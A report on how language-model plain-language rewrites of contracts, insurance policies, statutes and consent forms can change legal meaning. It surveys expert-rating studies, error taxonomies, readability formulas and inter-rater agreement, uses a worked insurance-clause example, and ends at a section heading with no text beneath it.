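# Meaning drift when language models rewrite binding legal and medical text

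## What a plain-language rewrite can change in a binding text

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rewrite a contract, insurance policy, statute or medical consent form in plain language within seconds. In this report, the source text is the original document and the rewrite is the model's version. The rewrite is meant to be easier to read while keeping the same legal force, which is what each clause requires, permits, forbids, covers or excludes, and for whom. Meaning drift is any difference between the source text and the rewrite that changes a right, duty, condition, limit or disclosed risk. Drift is hard to spot from the rewrite alone, because a sentence that has lost its exception is usually still clear and grammatical.

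### Why the exact words matter

The words of a contract create the duties they describe, so changing the words can change the duties. Baral (2026) writes in *LexFlip*, a study of automatic checks on legal rewrites, that someone who reads a news summary with a missing qualifier is mildly misinformed, while someone whose insurance clause has lost a qualifier may have no insurance. A statute binds everyone it covers, including people who have never read it. A consent form creates fewer duties and mainly records what a patient learned about a treatment before agreeing to it. Its wording still matters because the law requires doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that would matter to the patient's decision.

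A synonym that works in ordinary writing can make a legal text inaccurate. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), which defines legal meaning as conveying a text's details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law, gives an example from Quebec. "Automobile" and "vehicle" are interchangeable in conversation, but Quebec's *Automobile Insurance Act* (Québec Official Publisher's edition) defines an automobile as "any vehicle propelled by any power other than muscular force" and adapted for public highways but not for rails. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile.

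That definition affects who can claim compensation. The same Act defines an "accident" as an event in which an automobile causes damage, and a Quebec resident who suffers bodily injury in one can generally claim compensation from a public insurer regardless of fault. A pedestrian knocked down by a car has that claim, but one knocked down by an ordinary bicycle, with no car involved, does not. A rewrite that replaced "automobile" with "vehicle" would suggest otherwise. "Road vehicle" has yet another meaning. Under the definition for Quebec's tax rules on Revenu Québec's *Road Vehicle* page, it includes trailers with no motor and excludes motor-assisted bicycles. Readers can't work out these boundaries from the words alone. They need the definitions section, which is often many pages from the clause that someone has pasted into a chatbot.

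### Replacement texts, companion texts and new texts

How much harm drift causes depends on whether the rewrite replaces the source text or accompanies it. The parties sign a replacement text, or a legislature enacts it, in place of the source. A companion text appears beside a source text that remains binding. Dimitrov (2026) describes a companion tool from Manak Solicitors, a law firm in Kent, that summarises uploaded employment contracts, tenancy agreements and court judgments in plain English, in a choice of tones that includes "Gen Z" and "Sassy". The summaries that Docusign, an electronic-signature company, offers to signers are also companion texts.

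Who is harmed by an error in a rewrite can depend on whether the rewrite replaces the original text or only accompanies it. Suppose a language model omits the cap on an insurer's payments when it rewrites a policy. If both sides sign the rewrite as a replacement, the insurer may owe the whole loss. If the rewrite is only a companion text, the cap still applies, and the policyholder who never saw it has to pay for any loss above it.

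Rewriting also differs from generating because a rewrite can be checked against its source text. A new lease that a model drafts from an instruction has no source text, so a checker must instead judge whether it suits the parties and complies with the law. Many plain-language explanations involve both tasks, because they include examples, and an example is new text. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1, all since superseded) to explain Vietnamese legal articles in simple terms and add a practical example. The models struggled more with the examples than with the explanations. Two of Le's nine error types concern only examples: one that does not match the provision, and one that matches it but reaches the wrong legal conclusion.

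### How simplification causes drift

*Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language* (Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé, 2025) summarises plain-language guidelines, which recommend short sentences, active verbs, verbs in place of nouns, and everyday words in place of technical ones. This advice is sensible, but each of these edits changes wording that a condition may depend on.

Legal sentences are long partly because they attach exceptions to the main clause, and splitting a sentence can leave an exception attached to nothing, or to the wrong thing. In *Text Simplification for Legal Domain*, Garimella, Sancheti and colleagues (2022) ran several simplification programs, all older and weaker than today's chatbots, on contract clauses. One lease requires the Landlord to make certain repairs unless the Tenant's act or neglect made them necessary, in which case the Tenant must make them.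 One program moved the exception into its own sentence, beginning "This is unless", and followed it with a sentence that assigns the repairs "in this case" to the Landlord. Read in order, the output makes the Landlord responsible for repairs caused by the Tenant's neglect, the reverse of the lease.

Another of these programs only replaced rare words with more common ones. In the same lease, it changed both "Landlord" and "Tenant" to "owner", so readers could not tell who was responsible for repairs. It also changed the "demised premises" (the rented property) to the "deceased premises". The program usually did better than this, and across 150 sentences two legal experts rated how well it preserved meaning at 4.9 and 4.7 out of 5.

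Current models rarely make mistakes like that, and their substitutions are harder to catch. Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows a person to treat someone differently because of age if the treatment is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In an example from Zimina-Poirot and colleagues, ChatGPT rendered this as having "a good reason" and acting in a way that was "fair and reasonable". The original wording requires the means to be proportionate to the aim. An employer might have a good reason, behave decently, and still fail that test. The charity Citizens Advice had published its own human-written version, which is just as loose ("a good enough reason"). It also omits a point that ChatGPT kept, that the person who relies on the justification has to prove it. Unlike ChatGPT's version, it includes an example, a doctor's practice that gives free flu jabs only to patients over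 65.

Deletion is harder to judge, since any useful simplification leaves something out. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, offer a definition in terms of sets of facts. Write $S$ for the facts in the source text, $G$ for those in the generated text and $I$ for the facts that are important for the purpose at hand. Lost content is then

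$$(S \cap I) \setminus G,$$

the important source facts that the new text lacks. Removing a fact outside $I$ is ordinary summarising and no error. Additions work the same way: a new fact that belongs to $I$, such as a definition the reader needs, is a clarification, and a new fact outside $I$ is an error. Everything turns on $I$, which Vendeville and colleagues let vary with the audience. For a binding text that is awkward. An exception for policyholders in hospital is irrelevant to nearly everyone and decisive for a few, and whoever writes the rewrite does not know which kind of reader will turn up. The cautious course is to count anything with legal force as important. Ten annotators who applied this scheme to machine-simplified sentences from scientific abstracts marked lost content in about 20% of 2,659 annotations, more often than any other error, and out-of-scope additions in about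 16%. Those figures concern science writing and a mixed bag of systems from a 2024 competition, so they do not transfer to contracts.

Reordering a text can do harm even if every word stays the same. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) is a benchmark built from contracts with planted flaws, such as a required disclosure placed in an irrelevant or misleading section. A rewrite can create the same flaw by moving a cap from the clause it limits to a list of "other things to know".

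### The kinds of drift

The same edit can have different legal effects. Splitting a sentence, for example, may remove an exception from one clause and change the responsible party in another. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) sorts errors in simplified text of any kind into insertion, deletion and substitution. Substitution is too broad a category to be much use for binding texts, because it covers both a changed deadline and a changed debtor. Baral sorts by legal effect instead, and the following list builds on that inventory.

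- Omission: something that matters in the source text is missing from the rewrite. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of a clause with a maximum coverage amount whose simplification has none.
- Addition: the rewrite contains something that the source text does not support, such as cover for a risk that the clause never mentions.
- Modality: a duty (must), a permission (may) or a recommendation (should) turns into one of the others. Baral's central example is the French *doit* (must) replaced by *peut* (may).
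- Party: the right or duty moves to someone else, as when "insured" and "insurer" change places.
- Scope: the clause reaches more or fewer people, things or events, as when "all" becomes "some". A lost "not" is the extreme case.
- Quantity: an amount, a percentage or a cap changes.
- Timing: a deadline, its starting point or the order of events changes, as when "before" becomes "after".
- Defined terms: an everyday word replaces a word to which the document or the law gives a special meaning.
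- Severity or likelihood: a risk sounds milder, graver, rarer or commoner than in the source text.

One rewrite can fall into several of these categories at once, and annotation schemes define the categories differently. Beauchemin and colleagues, for instance, count a consistency error when a simplification alternates between "automobile" and "vehicle", but not when it replaces "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout. Yet they use that same substitution to show that legal synonyms are unsafe.

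Replacing "must" with "should" in a rewrite can cancel a duty, while replacing it with "have to" mostly changes the tone. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, distinguish "must", which marks strong obligation and often has an institutional tone, from "should", which commonly gives advice, and "have to", which often points to practical constraints. "Need to" suits instructions. Hart and colleagues also found that AI-written text uses words of obligation less than present-day human writing does, mainly because it uses "should", "have to" and "had to" less often. They studied stories, answers to questions and essays, so their counts cannot show whether models weaken "must" when rewriting a text.

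### One insurance clause, worked through

Take an invented clause with a duty, a deadline, an exception and a cap.

> The Insured shall, within 14 days of discovering any loss caused by water escaping from a pipe, give the Insurer written notice of that loss, failing which the Insurer shall not be liable for it, save where the Insured was in hospital throughout those 14 days. The Insurer's liability for any one loss shall not exceed 10,000 dollars.

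A faithful rewrite might run:

> If water escaping from a pipe causes you a loss, you must tell us in writing within 14 days of finding the loss. If you do not, we will not pay for it, unless you were in hospital for all of those 14 days. The most we will pay for any one loss is 10,000 dollars.

Even this version is accurate only if "the Insured" means just the reader. If the policy defines the term to include a spouse, the rewrite needs a note explaining who "you" covers.

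Suppose a pipe bursts and the policyholder finds $18,000 of damage on 1 March. If she writes to the insurer by 15 March, she recovers $10,000. The table shows what happens if she relies on a faulty companion text instead, with the circumstances changed where necessary.

| Change in the rewrite | Kind of drift | Cost to the policyholder |
|---|---|---|
| "you should tell us in writing", with no mention of a penalty | Modality, omission | She writes on 20 March and loses the 10,000 dollars |
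| "in writing" is missing | Omission | She telephones on 2 March, never writes, and loses the 10,000 dollars |
| "we must tell you in writing" | Party | She waits for a letter until the deadline has passed |
| "within 14 days of the leak starting" | Timing | The pipe has leaked behind a wall since January; she thinks she is too late and does not claim |
| The exception for hospital is missing | Omission | She comes home after three weeks in hospital and gives up a valid claim |
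| "unless you were in hospital during those 14 days" | Scope | She spends one night in hospital, thinks this excuses a late notice, and loses the 10,000 dollars |
| The cap is missing | Omission | She orders 18,000 dollars' worth of repairs and is 8,000 dollars short |
| "If a leak causes you a loss" | Scope | She expects payment for a leaking roof, which this clause does not cover |
| "We will also pay for a hotel during repairs" | Addition | She pays the hotel bill herself |

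The wrong starting date and the missing hospital exception make the cover look narrower than it is. The policyholder in those rows never files a claim, so there is no refusal or dispute that might reveal the error. Complaints and court cases will therefore tend to undercount this kind of drift.

Suppose a consent form says, "This procedure carries a risk of permanent facial weakness, which occurs in approximately 2% of patients." A faithful rewrite is "About 2 in every 100 people who have this operation are left with weakness in the face that never goes away." Changing the ending to "have weakness in the face for a while" misstates the severity. Beginning with "Very rarely, people are left with" misstates the likelihood, or at least allows a far more reassuring reading than 2 in 100. "Some people notice weakness in the face afterwards" omits both the permanence and the frequency. A singer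 who would have refused or postponed the operation might agree to it after reading any of these altered versions. She would not have made an informed choice, even if the operation went well.

### What a readability score measures

Writers of plain language often check their work with a readability score, a number computed from features such as sentence length and word difficulty. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a US school grade:

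$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The older Flesch reading ease score uses the same two ratios but runs the other way, so that a higher number means easier text:

$$\text{ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The invented insurance clause has 58 words, 2 sentences and 93 syllables, with the figures read aloud. That makes grade 14.6 and a reading ease of 41.7. The faithful rewrite has 56 words, 3 sentences and 72 syllables, for grade 6.9 and a reading ease of 79.1. Now change five words in it:

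> If water escaping from a pipe causes you a loss, you may tell us in writing within 40 days of finding the loss. If you do not, we will not pay for it, unless you were in hospital for some of those 40 days. The least we will pay for any one loss is 10,000 dollars.

The duty has become a permission, the deadline is 26 days too long, the exception is too wide and the cap has become a guaranteed minimum. The counts are still 56, 3 and 72, so both scores are unchanged. Neither formula uses the source text, so neither score can reflect a change in meaning.

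Some insurance laws still rely on such scores. The Florida Senate's *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023) requires a policy form to have a reading ease score of at least 45, or an equivalent result on another approved test, and to meet certain layout requirements. Scored on its own, the invented source clause would fail, while the faithful and false rewrites would both pass easily. *I'm not convinced the readability laws work* (2019), a trade-press column in Insurance Journal, complains that such laws do not address the content of policies at all. North Dakota's readability law, in the copy hosted by Counsel Stack, does allow for wording that has to stay difficult. An insurer can have defined words, medical terminology and legally required language excepted if it identifies them and certifies that they qualify.

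Garimella and colleagues' results show that the Flesch-Kincaid grade also misses changes in meaning in real output. One of their programs was trained by reinforcement learning, with the Flesch-Kincaid grade as part of its reward. It lowered the average grade of contract sentences from 41.6 to 15.0. A program trained to split sentences reached a similar grade, 14.7. The two legal experts rated the sentence-splitter's preservation of meaning at 4.7 and 4.5 out of 5, but each gave the program trained on the score 1.3. That program's version of the lease clause about repairs says the Tenant receives notice by e-mail and mentions a condition of employment, neither of which is in the original.

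## Expert comparisons of contracts and insurance clauses

The most direct way to find meaning drift is to have someone with legal training compare the rewrite with the source, which a readability score does not do. Two studies have done this for contracts and insurance policies. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Samuel Becher reviewed rewrites of well-known companies' consumer terms and noted the problems they found. A team at Université Laval in Quebec paid five law students to score 297 rewritten insurance passages. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

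### Consumer contracts

In *How Smart Are Smart Readers*, Arbel and Becher (2025) call a tool a "smart reader" if it uses a language model to simplify contracts and privacy policies for consumers. Their chapter came out in a Cambridge handbook in February 2025, but they did the work in 2023 with the models of that time, including GPT-4 and an early Claude. They asked the models for short, simple text that lost no information and kept the necessary legal concepts.

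The main figures vary between versions. In their 2023 abstract, Arbel and Becher report that the rewrites were 66.9% shorter, saved 14 minutes and 41 seconds of reading, and turned college-level text into text fifth-graders could read. Public Citizen's blog post *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses* includes another, apparently earlier version, in which the rewrites were 49% shorter.

Arbel's (2024) website has an automatically generated summary of the chapter with results by model. Only the best model, Claude-001, reached a fifth-grade reading level, lowering the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 5.6, to 5.4. The average reduction across all models was 1.47 grades, and some models made the contracts harder to read.

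The clause-by-clause findings below come from the same summary, which needs to be read with some care. Arbel's website also has an automatic summary of one of his later papers, *The Readability of Contracts* (2024), that describes modern contracts as "overwhelmingly unreadable". The paper's abstract reports nearly the opposite, that consumer agreements score about the same as daily news, so the summary is itself an example of meaning drift.

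Arbel and Becher listed eleven "traps" in Spotify's terms, meaning provisions likely to catch an unwary customer, and checked whether rewrites of the whole contract by ChatGPT-Turbo and Claude covered them. Both models covered most, but their omissions differed, so someone who used both might have learned more than someone who used one. Some flaws came from "chunking", or feeding a long contract to the model in pieces. Arbel and Becher expected that problem to pass, and models can now easily process whole contracts.

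They then gave GPT-4 single clauses that matter to consumers. Netflix's cancellation clause makes payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". GPT-4 dropped that qualification and wrote that Netflix could not refund payments. A subscriber who reads the rewrite still has a right to a refund where the law requires one, but she is less likely to ask for it. With the original clause, she would still need to know what the applicable law permits, but she could at least see that there was something to look up.

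GPT-4 did worse on the *Wall Street Journal*'s arbitration clause, which sends most disputes to a private arbitrator and has the subscriber give up jury trials and class actions. The rewrite left out the customer's right to complain to state or federal agencies. It also changed the meaning of "intellectual property" and "equitable relief" (court orders to do or stop doing something, as opposed to money), and made the arbitration requirement less prominent. The rewrite was much easier to read, with its reading level falling from PhD to eighth grade.

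Arbel and Becher had smaller complaints about five other rewrites. The right-hand column applies the kinds of drift listed earlier.

| Clause | Problem in GPT-4's rewrite | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, changes to the agreement | Implies that the company can simply change the terms, although a change takes effect only if the company communicates it | Omission |
| Airbnb, data from third parties | Leaves out friend lists, and misleads about consent to background checks and about sharing with insurers | Omission, scope |
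| Amazon, customer reviews | Leaves out some restrictions, and makes the customer's legal promises sound less serious than they are | Omission |
| Amazon, risk of loss | Tells customers that goods "are yours" once the carrier has them, but not clearly that they bear the loss if delivery fails | Omission |
| Spotify, limits on liability | Puts simpler, inexact phrases in place of legal terms | Defined terms |

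GPT-4 followed the intended logic of Yahoo's privacy policy, but the policy itself was inconsistent, and simplifying it could not fix that.

Arbel and Becher showed that GPT-4 could lose a right or a qualification even when the prompt told it to lose nothing. Their results don't give an error rate, because they chose important and difficult clauses, judged the rewrites themselves, and had no second group of readers to check their judgments.

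### Quebec insurance passages

Beauchemin and colleagues wanted scores that others could reuse, which requires more passages, more raters and a fixed scale. Their collection, FrJUDGE, draws on two standard Quebec insurance forms, one for homes and one for cars. They picked passages of one to five sentences that scored as hard to read on a French version of the Flesch formula, then asked GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite them in simple French sentences with the same meaning. They did not mention insurance or law in the prompt. The rewrites cost less than 5 US dollars to generate, and the budget for scoring them was 5,000.

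The team capped each rewrite at 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which may itself have caused some errors. A passage of five long sentences could need more than 100 tokens, and a rewrite cut off at the cap would look like an omission.

The raters were native French speakers in at least their second year of law school. They practised on 15 passages, got feedback, and then spent at most five minutes on each pair of texts. The definition of legal meaning they used combines two of 22 criteria that the legal scholar Margaret Hagan proposed for judging AI answers to legal questions.

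Scoring took three steps. A rater first assigned the passage to one of 18 classes, such as an exclusion, a duty of the insured or a rule about premiums. The class had no effect on the score, but it made the rater think about what a clause of that sort has to contain. Next came a choice of bracket:

- 7 to 10: the rewrite seems to convey the details and exceptions properly.
- 2 to 6: it seems imprecise and slightly misrepresents the law.
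- 1: it is obviously wrong.

Finally, the rater started from the top of the bracket and subtracted one point for each error, with a minimum score of 1. The four error types were hallucinations (additions), omissions, consistency errors (using a simpler term in some places but not others) and confusions. Confusions are factual mismatches. For example, the policy may require the insured to report a claim as soon as possible, while the rewrite has something else. Baral reports that omissions were the most frequent.

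The top score of 10 means only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved". The researchers softened the label because most of the students were reluctant to declare two legal texts equivalent.

In one published example, the policy describes the named insured as the vehicle's actual owner (*propriétaire réel*) and the holder of its registration. GPT-4 Turbo split this into two sentences and wrote that the insured *possède* the vehicle, which can mean either owning it or merely having it. The rewrite scored 8 for legal meaning but was rated only "as simple to read" as the original, so any precision it lost did not make the text easier to read.

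### Strict and lenient raters

The five students rated the quality of the same rewrites differently. The averages and standard deviations below are from Beauchemin and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from the averages.

| Rater | Average score | Standard deviation | Rewrites scored below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.55 | 3.06 | at least 27% |
| B | 7.35 | 3.10 | at least 29% |
| C | 7.94 | 2.96 | at least 23% |
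| D | 4.36 | 3.25 | at least 63% |
| E | 4.33 | 3.53 | at least 63% |

The lowest possible score is 1, which is 9 points below the maximum of 10. Rater C's average is 2.06 points below the maximum, so C must have scored at least 23% of the rewrites (2.06/9) below 10. The real share is higher, because many of the low scores were above 1.

Raters A, B and C gave more 10s, while D and E gave more 1s. Any two raters gave the same score only 25.96% of the time. To judge whether that is better than luck, Beauchemin and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

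$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the raters had assigned the same set of scores at random. Full agreement gives 1 and random scoring gives about 0. Researchers commonly want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, but the students' scores gave 0.10. These figures imply that random scoring would have produced matching scores about 17% of the time, not far below the 26% observed.

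That version of alpha is nominal, meaning it treats the scores as unordered labels, so a disagreement between 9 and 10 counts as much as one between 1 and 10. When Baral recomputed alpha with credit for near misses, it rose to 0.325, which is still poor. On 63% of the passages, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart.

The students agreed much more on the type of clause they were reading, with an alpha of 0.55 for the 18 classes. They could often tell that a passage was an exclusion, for example, but then disagreed about whether the rewrite had kept its meaning.

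Part of the split probably comes from the scale. Suppose a rewrite of the invented water-damage clause from the previous section omits the exception for policyholders in hospital. One rater considers the rewrite accurate on the whole, starts from 10, takes off a point for the omission and gives it 9. Another considers a clause without its exception imprecise, starts from 6 and gives it 5. Both raters found the same error, but it lowered each score by only one point, while their choice of starting bracket made a difference of four.

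Beauchemin and colleagues suggest instead that some raters used their legal knowledge to fill in context and case law missing from the passage. They don't regard the disagreement as a defect, since lawyers do interpret texts differently, and they point out that the only complete test of a rewrite would be to argue it before a tribunal. This is a reasonable defence of the collection, but it leaves open how often GPT-4 Turbo changed the meaning. The typical rewrite was accurate by the lenient raters' averages and imprecise by the strict raters'. Three of the five student raters happened to be lenient. If three had been strict, a majority vote could have gone the other way on many passages for the same rewrites.

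The team averaged the five raters' scores to produce its final labels, but averaging hides disagreement among the raters. If three raters give a rewrite 10 and two give it 1, its label is 6.4, even though no rater scored it near the middle. The team then trained JUDGEBERT, an automatic scorer, on these averages.

Although the five students disagreed, the table shows that even the most lenient found something wrong with nearly a quarter or more of the rewrites. Some of these faults were no doubt small, and consistency errors don't necessarily change anyone's rights. Still, all five students found fault too often for anyone to rely on such rewrites without checking them.

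### Clauses without their contract

Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor the students saw the rest of the policy, which could raise or lower the scores. For example, one original passage deletes part of an exclusion "under the following conditions", which the rewrite changes to "under certain conditions". On its own, this looks like a serious loss, because the reader no longer knows where to find the conditions. In a full rewrite of the policy, the list might come straight afterwards and restore most of the lost meaning.

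Conversely, a rewrite can look fine until someone reads it with a definition or an exclusion from another page. The rest of a contract contains a good deal of information about any one term, and a rater who sees only an isolated passage doesn't have it. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked people to predict them from the remaining text. Lay readers got about half of them right, twice the rate expected by chance, and lawyers and law students did slightly better.

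Meaning drift affects insurance more than most subjects because insurance exceptions have their own exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply nested rules, includes a test based on London construction policies. The test's policy never pays to fix a defective part. It pays for damage that the defect causes to other property, but not for damage done only to reach the defect. On projects worth at least £100 million, it also covers that access damage, unless the defect was in the design. On projects worth at least £500 million, it covers access damage even for design defects.

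Suppose a rewrite drops only the words about design. A builder with a £200 million project and a design defect would then expect money for access damage and not get it. For a £600 million project, a reader of the shortened text would still reach the right answer, and for a £50 million project the missing words make no difference. The omission can be harmless or ruinous, depending on two other provisions and the size of the project, and a rater who sees only the sentence about design knows none of these.

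Scoring whole policies would be better but far more expensive. Beauchemin and colleagues mention a collection of expert-annotated contracts that, by one estimate, cost millions of dollars.

### Newer models

Few studies have repeated these comparisons with models from 2025 and 2026. As of September 2026, Baral knew of no annotated collection in any language, other than FrJUDGE, on the preservation of legal meaning. Newer models very likely drop fewer exceptions than GPT-4 Turbo did, but how many fewer is unknown.

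There is more research on related tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models write 8,956 new contract clauses. A panel of three models graded the clauses for legal risk, and humans reviewed about a tenth. The panel rated 23.9% ready for use and placed about 59% in the two grades below "generally safe" but above the worst. Clauses for consumer contracts scored worse than clauses for deals between businesses or with governments. The clauses had no source text, so the figures don't measure drift. Stronger models would probably do better.

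Their scoring rule deserves copying, though. The grade of a clause is the grade of its worst defect:

$$R_{final}(x) = \max_{d \in D} s_d(x)$$

Here $s_d(x)$ is the severity, from 1 to 5, of clause $x$ on quality $d$. Good grammar cannot make up for an unlawful waiver, whereas under FrJUDGE's rule a rewrite that loses the cap on cover can still score 9 out of 10. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns AI answers to questions about leases, also considers "decisive conditions" separately. These are the exceptions and missing facts that could change the answer.

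Neither Arbel and Becher nor the Laval team compared the models with people rewriting the same clauses, so we don't know how many of the errors a careful human would also have made. The comparison would be useful because human rewriters lose legal detail too, as happened in the Citizens Advice version of the Equality Act. In a test of contract drafting, LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced reliable work 73.3% of the time, against 70% for the best human lawyer.

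### The case for an imperfect rewrite

Arbel and Becher found all these errors and still recommend smart readers for everyday transactions, because they consider a flawed rewrite better than knowing nothing about the contract. Very few people read standard terms before accepting them, and nobody hires a lawyer to check a streaming subscription. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026), summing up earlier research, reports that most users consent to privacy policies without engaging with the content at all. Arbel and Becher add that customers' ignorance benefits sellers, who can hide harsh terms in text that is hard to interpret but easy to enforce. Better-informed customers would give sellers more reason to offer fair terms.

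People can also misunderstand the original text. *Read But Not Understood*, a study of homeowners insurance, found that showing people the policy wording improved their understanding only moderately in some scenarios and made their answers less accurate in others. They had particular trouble when a policy granted broad cover and then excluded part of it. They might well learn more from a mostly accurate rewrite of such a clause than from the clause itself.

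However, a rewrite that misstates or omits a right can leave a reader worse off than no rewrite at all. A Netflix subscriber who reads that Netflix cannot give refunds may not ask for one, though she might have asked if she had never read the terms. Similarly, a newspaper subscriber who knows nothing about the arbitration clause could still complain to a state agency, but if she reads a list of her options that leaves this one out, she may conclude that she can't. Omitting a duty does less harm by this comparison, because someone who had read nothing would not have known about the duty either.

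Arbel's later research also weakens the case for smart readers. *The Readability of Contracts* found that consumer contracts are already about as readable as the news, so difficult language is probably not the main reason people skip them. Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, quotes Arbel as suggesting that the resources spent on simplifying contract language could have gone elsewhere. Length may still put people off, and the rewrites cut the average reading time from almost 21 minutes to about six. Of the things smart readers do, shortening has the best chance of getting people to read contracts, but it is also the most likely to leave out rights and exceptions, since it cuts the text by two thirds.

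Arbel and Becher (2022) also concede, in *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, that mistakes are inevitable, that firms could word their contracts to fool the software, and that consumers may not use it even if it is free. In a longer article of the same year, *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, they warn that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too early. That would leave consumers worse off if the rewrites meant to make contracts more transparent omitted some of their rights.

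Their argument works best for someone about to click "I accept" on a cheap service, who would otherwise read nothing and has little to lose. It is much weaker for the insurance clauses in FrJUDGE. A policyholder with a burst pipe has a good reason to open the policy or phone the insurer, so the rewrite should be compared with the clause itself rather than with an unread contract. If the rewrite omits the 14-day deadline, she could lose the whole claim by trusting the rewrite.

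## Error counts in rewritten statutes and regulations

People who want to know what a statute requires usually read an explanation of it, which a language model may now have written. An error in the explanation doesn't change the law, but it can mislead readers about their rights. When a government uses a model to revise the rules themselves, an error that officials miss can become law. Researchers have counted errors in explanations of statutes, but governments that use models to revise their rules have published almost nothing about accuracy.

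### Sixty Vietnamese articles

Le chose 20 hard articles from each of Vietnam's Penal Code, Civil Code and Land Law. Some had several exceptions and conditions, some used abstract terms such as "contrary to social ethics", and some had to be applied in a sequence of steps. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1 each explained every article twice, producing 480 outputs.

Five law students rated the outputs for accuracy and marked errors using Le's nine types. Two students marked each output independently, and the group then settled their differences. Before that discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which is interpreted much like Krippendorff's alpha. The law students who scored insurance passages for Beauchemin and colleagues reached an alpha of only 0.10. The two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but agreeing that an exception is missing is probably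 easier than agreeing on how much it should lower the score.

| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core element omitted | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 | 80 |
| Exception omitted | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 85 |
| Invented information | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 | 71 |
| Legal term misinterpreted | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 | 98 |
| Oversimplification | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 73 |
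| Referenced article not taken into account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-contradiction | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| Irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 57 |
| Example with a wrong legal conclusion | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 | 110 |
| Total errors | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 | 594 |
| Accuracy rating (out of 5) | 3.78 | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.39 | |

The 594 errors come to about 1.2 per output. The students found 80 omissions of a core element (a condition, person, right or duty) and 85 omissions of an exception.

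These counts don't show what share of the outputs contained errors, because one output can contain several. Le notes that Gemini 1.5 Pro produced many outputs with none. GPT-4o's 168 errors could be spread across all 120 of its outputs or concentrated in 40. Only Grok-1 made fewer errors than it produced outputs, 89 errors in 120 outputs, so at least 31 of its outputs had none. The 85 missing exceptions affected at most 85 of the 480 outputs, or 18%.

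Two other features of the design make the counts harder to interpret. The models ran at a setting that allows little random variation, so a model's second explanation of an article probably resembled its first, and the same mistake could easily be counted twice. The categories also overlap. Le defines oversimplification as losing critical legal nuance, which also happens when an explanation leaves out an exception.

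For a binding text, the row for omitted exceptions is the most informative, because the four models hardly differ on it. Grok-1 made less than half as many errors as Claude 3 Opus and never omitted a core element, but it omitted 21 exceptions to Claude's 19, so it was no safer for a reader whose case falls under an exception. Le calls Grok-1 the safest model and says its failures are almost entirely bad examples, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where omitted exceptions make up nearly a quarter of its errors.

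### The most accurate model made the most errors

Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy rating, 4.71 out of 5, and also the most errors. The same five students produced both results. Part of the explanation lies in how Le calculated the rating:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.4P + 0.3C + 0.2L + 0.1E$$

Here $P$ is how well the explanation preserves the core rule, $C$ is its completeness, $L$ is its clarity and $E$ is the relevance of its example, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An explanation that leaves out an exception and gets 3 for completeness and 5 for everything else still has an accuracy score of 4.4. An example that reaches the wrong legal conclusion can lower the score by at most 0.4 points, and it may not lower it at all, because the criterion covers only whether the example is appropriate. Claude 3 Opus produced more of these wrong conclusions than any other model.

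Claude misinterpreted more legal terms than any other model, 41 in all, and had particular trouble with the different kinds of invalid civil transaction. Le thinks Claude's average stayed high because it handled the simpler parts of each article well, even though it failed on the hardest parts. Readers most need help with those parts, so the average rating is a poor guide to which model to trust.

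The prompt's request for a practical example inflated the error counts, since 167 errors fall in the two categories for examples. Without them, the rate drops to about 0.9 errors per output. The rate for the explanations alone is even lower, because some of the invented information, especially Grok-1's, was also in the examples. The prompt also lacked an instruction to keep every condition and exception, which might have prevented some of the omissions.

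It is odd that every error count for referenced articles is zero. Statutes often refer to each other, and the models received one article at a time, so they could have known the others only from training. Perhaps the chosen articles contained few references that mattered, or the students did not look them up.

Le acknowledges that law students may miss subtle errors that a practising lawyer would catch. The four models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones would very likely do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the test. Le also had 253 lay people rate how readable the explanations were, but those ratings don't show that the raters understood the law.

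Le attributes the models' different habits to their training. By this explanation, Grok-1 stayed close to the text because it had less safety training, GPT-4o became vague because it had more, and Claude overreached because Anthropic trained it to be helpful. Le did not test this explanation, which would require comparing versions of the same model that differ only in their training.

### German health articles and specialised models

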